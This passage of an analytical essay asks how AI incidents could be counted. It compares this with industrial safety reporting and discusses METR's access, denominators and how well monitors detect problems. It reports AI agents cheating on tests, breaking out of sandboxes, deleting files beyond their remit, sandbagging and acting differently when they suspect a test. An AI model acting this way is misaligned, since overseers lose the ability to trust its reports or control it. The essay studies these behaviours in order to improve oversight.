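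| Pipeline leak | Leaks by company and cause, with miles of pipe | Leak of model weights or credentials | The developer, its cloud provider or the credentials' owner |
| Deferred maintenance | Almost nothing | Skipped or shortened safety tests | The developer |
| Severe injury | Reports by employer, with many missing | Serious harm to a user | The user, family, doctors and courts, plus the developer's logs |

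A count is useful for comparing companies if its definition is consistent, detection does not depend on the company's goodwill, there is a denominator and the company is named. None of the six AI events has a count that meets all four conditions.

| AI event | Consistent definition? | Detection without the developer? | Denominator? | Company named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | A voluntary federal one | Only if a victim or researcher notices | Only for two sets of tests | If someone discloses it |
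| Safeguard or monitor failure | No | Outside testers find some | No | If someone discloses it |
| Exceeding permissions | A voluntary federal one, hard to apply | Customers could check their own logs | No | Rarely |
| Leak of weights or credentials | Fairly clear | If the stolen material turns up | Unnecessary for weights, missing for credentials | If someone discloses it |
| Skipped or shortened tests | No | No | No | Rarely |
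| Serious harm to a user | An EU one, but the cause is often in dispute | Yes | Only rough totals of users | In lawsuits and the press |

Containment failures are the closest to countable. The federal practices published in October define a control incident without requiring harm. A developer could apply that definition to its logs for a quarter and publish the total along with the number of runs. For now, outsiders see only the failures that a developer chose to search for and disclose.

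Safeguard failures are harder to count because they can last so long. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A simple count would treat this gap the same as a one-hour outage. Counting days out of service would be better, much as the nuclear regulator allows for how long a fault lasted. The report also disclosed that some agents had worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both, but readers can't tell how many other lapses it left out.

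A gauge can show whether a gas pipeline has exceeded its maximum pressure, but an AI agent's limits are partly technical and partly a matter of what its user meant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent evidently had the technical ability to delete the file, but a sensible employee would have asked first. One company might record this as an agent exceeding its permissions, and another as a badly written request.

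A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing goes missing as gas does from a leaking pipe. The developer may find out only if it was monitoring its outgoing traffic or if the weights turn up elsewhere. Even a plain count of weight thefts would be informative, because so few companies train frontier models. Leaked passwords are much more common, so a count of those would need a denominator.

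Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in documents called system cards. These rarely show which tests the developer planned and then dropped, or how much time it originally allowed for testing. Outsiders can learn hardly any more about industrial maintenance. Refineries mostly keep their figures on overdue inspections private, and the public learned about BP's overdue equipment tests from investigators after the Texas City explosion.

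Serious harm to users is the easiest of the six for outsiders to detect, because victims and their families can report it themselves. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, until the people affected report them. Establishing the cause is harder. When a slicer cuts off a worker's finger, the cause is obvious, but it may take a trial to decide how far a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

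Industry's public records are incomplete too. The FAA's list of runway incursions names airports but not airlines, and offshore equipment reports don't name companies. Michigan employers didn't report most amputations to OSHA, but hospital records there revealed the omissions. Transluce's search for traces of OpenAI's agents on the open web was a first step toward a similar independent record for AI, though nobody has one complete enough to check a developer's count.

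This problem extends beyond the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Test results as a substitute

Published test results have three properties that AI incident counts lack: every model is tested on the same scenarios, the tester can examine every run, and the results give a rate for a named model. But they measure behaviour in a test, while outsiders want to know about behaviour in use.

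Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent. A gap that wide can help a customer choose between models, even if the exact rates would differ in the customer's own work.

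Each score is an average across the 25 scenarios, so models with the same score can have different patterns of cheating. A model would score 4 per cent if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A customer could keep the first model away from that kind of task, but occasional cheating across all tasks is much harder to plan for.

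The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar comparison on hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each of five models. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that the institute counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. Rates ranged from 7.8 per cent (about 37 runs) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (about 67 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, so a count that relied on agents to report themselves would miss most of the cheating.

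Both Anthropic models in the institute's tests cheated less than any of the three OpenAI models. Gray Swan's figures for the two companies' newest models show the reverse. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither set supports a general ranking of the companies.

Audits of hacking tests have produced even larger differences. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models and found that 37.1 per cent of their passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a hacking benchmark, and another had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs.

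Part of the difference comes from the denominator. The 22 models passed 41.5 per cent of runs, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so cheated passes were 15.4 per cent of all runs, less than half the headline figure. That 15.4 per cent is still about 50 times NIST's 0.3 per cent, so most of the gap must come from the choice of models and tasks, or from how thoroughly the auditors looked for cheating.

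The tendency to cheat also depends on the wording of the task. Kouremetis found that strict instructions reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to. Companies write their own instructions for the agents they use, so a published rate may not apply to any of those agents.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

Developers also publish their own misbehaviour rates. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 on the same kind of test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These rates don't show how often the models escape in ordinary use, because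 most ordinary runs don't leave stray credentials within an agent's reach.

In simplified form:

**rate in use = share of runs with an opportunity × chance that the model takes it**

The testers create the opportunity, so the test estimates only the chance that the model takes it. A 3.1 per cent chance would mean about three events per million ordinary runs if one run in 10,000 offers an opportunity, and 310 if one in 100 does. Outsiders have no figure for how often such opportunities arise.

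A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas a pipe corrodes at the same speed whether or not an inspector is watching. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed such awareness among its limitations and warned that it might be more common than the company believed.

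Suppose a model treats 90 per cent of runs as possible tests and never misbehaves in them. If its overall rate of misbehaviour is 3.1 per cent, it must have misbehaved in 31 per cent of the other runs. The published rate would then be a tenth of the rate in runs the model treats as real work.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. During the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude said it believed it was in a simulation, and a model may take risks in a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere. Evidence from ordinary use is needed to tell which effect is larger.

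### What METR could see

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from agents working inside their companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies shared nonpublic information with METR, including information on internal usage, so at least some of the data for the denominator of an incident rate exists. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the risk report, mentions 44 documented cases of misalignment, in which models pursued aims their developers did not intend. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from these cases without the usage figures.

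In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

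The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding is more useful than the verdict of low risk for interpreting a low incident count, because weak monitoring can produce one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

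When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also had to base its confidence partly on weeks of public release without major incidents. An early version of that model had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that a reviewer with special access can be unaware of an incident because the developer is unaware of it too.

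METR's access has since improved. According to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic can still withhold evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If Anthropic redacted evidence about incidents in the same way, outsiders might learn that METR was worried without learning how many incidents there had been.

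*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. For counting incidents, the revocable access is the bigger problem, because yearly counts are of little use if the company can end them after a bad year. Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that embedded evaluators should report incidents as part of their role. A published METR count with a denominator would be better than anything outsiders have now.

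### Whistleblowers and securities filings

A whistleblower can reveal an event that a company would have kept quiet, but usually not how often such events happen, because people are more likely to come forward about something shocking than about a routine event like a blocked login. Their accounts are still a good check on published counts. If a published count lists zero escapes, for example, one well-documented escape is enough to disprove it.

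Investors will also have securities filings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed a registration statement, the document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. A company can be liable for misleading investors in this document, which makes it more reliable than a blog post. But the standard form requires companies to disclose material risks, not the number of containment failures per million runs.

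In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so a company may not have to disclose that its AI agent broke into another firm's database. When a company does disclose an incident, investors depend on its explanation of the cause. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation.

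### What zero or five incidents would reveal

Suppose a law made developers publish every containment failure they detected, and they all obeyed. In the counting identity, the shares reported and published would both be 100 per cent, leaving detection as the unknown share. If a developer published five incidents, the best estimate of the true total would be:

**5 ÷ 0.20 = 25, if it detected 20 per cent of them**

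**5 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 6, if it detected 80 per cent of them**

Luck also affects how many incidents a developer catches. The table shows which true totals are consistent with each published count at 95 per cent confidence, assuming that the developer is equally likely to catch each incident, independently of the others.

| Published count | True total if detection is 20% | True total if detection is 80% |
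|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 10 to 54 | 5 to 10 |

A developer with poor monitoring could therefore publish a zero after 16 incidents, while a developer with good monitoring published five after only six.

Monitors could plausibly have a high or a low detection rate. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's risk report, monitors caught over 80 per cent of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. In practice, nobody at Anthropic noticed any of the four known Claude break-ins as they happened. A developer could estimate its detection rate by having an outside body stage harmless violations at random times and counting how many its monitors caught. Publishing that rate would be almost as useful to outsiders as publishing the incidents.

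To compare companies, an outsider would also need a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the answer. Suppose two developers each had ten incidents. Developer A's agents take six minutes and 30 actions per job, while Developer B's take 20 hours and 1,000 actions.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Agent hours | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Actions | 30 million | 20 million |
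| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 500 |
| Incidents per 100,000 agent hours | 10 | 2.5 |
| Incidents per million actions | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Developer B looks 50 times worse per run, four times better per hour and slightly worse per action. Runs are probably the worst of these denominators, because one run can last a few minutes and another more than a day. Agent hours would be better, especially with separate totals for agents that can reach the internet. The FAA divides runway incursions by takeoffs and landings for a similar reason, since aircraft can't cause an incursion while cruising. No frontier developer regularly publishes its number of runs, agent hours or actions alongside an incident count.

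### Unpublished, undefined and undetected

Developers could publish some of the missing numbers now. They have, or could compile, agent hours, the unauthorised connections in their logs, the days each safeguard was out of service and the safety tests they planned but did not run. A legal duty to publish would be enough to make these numbers public. Governments also withhold useful information. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it.

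For other events, there is no agreement yet on what to count. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. A regulator could count how often agents used a password they were not given, but to count attempts to escape human control, it would need a way to establish what the model was trying to do.

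Some events are defined clearly enough, but even an honest developer might miss them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Each poor answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Sidhu and colleagues warn that when an incident involves many agents, the agents' memory systems may not keep enough information for investigators to trace what happened.

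Like the corrosion at Davis-Besse, such events would stay out of any count until somebody detected them, even if the law required a report.
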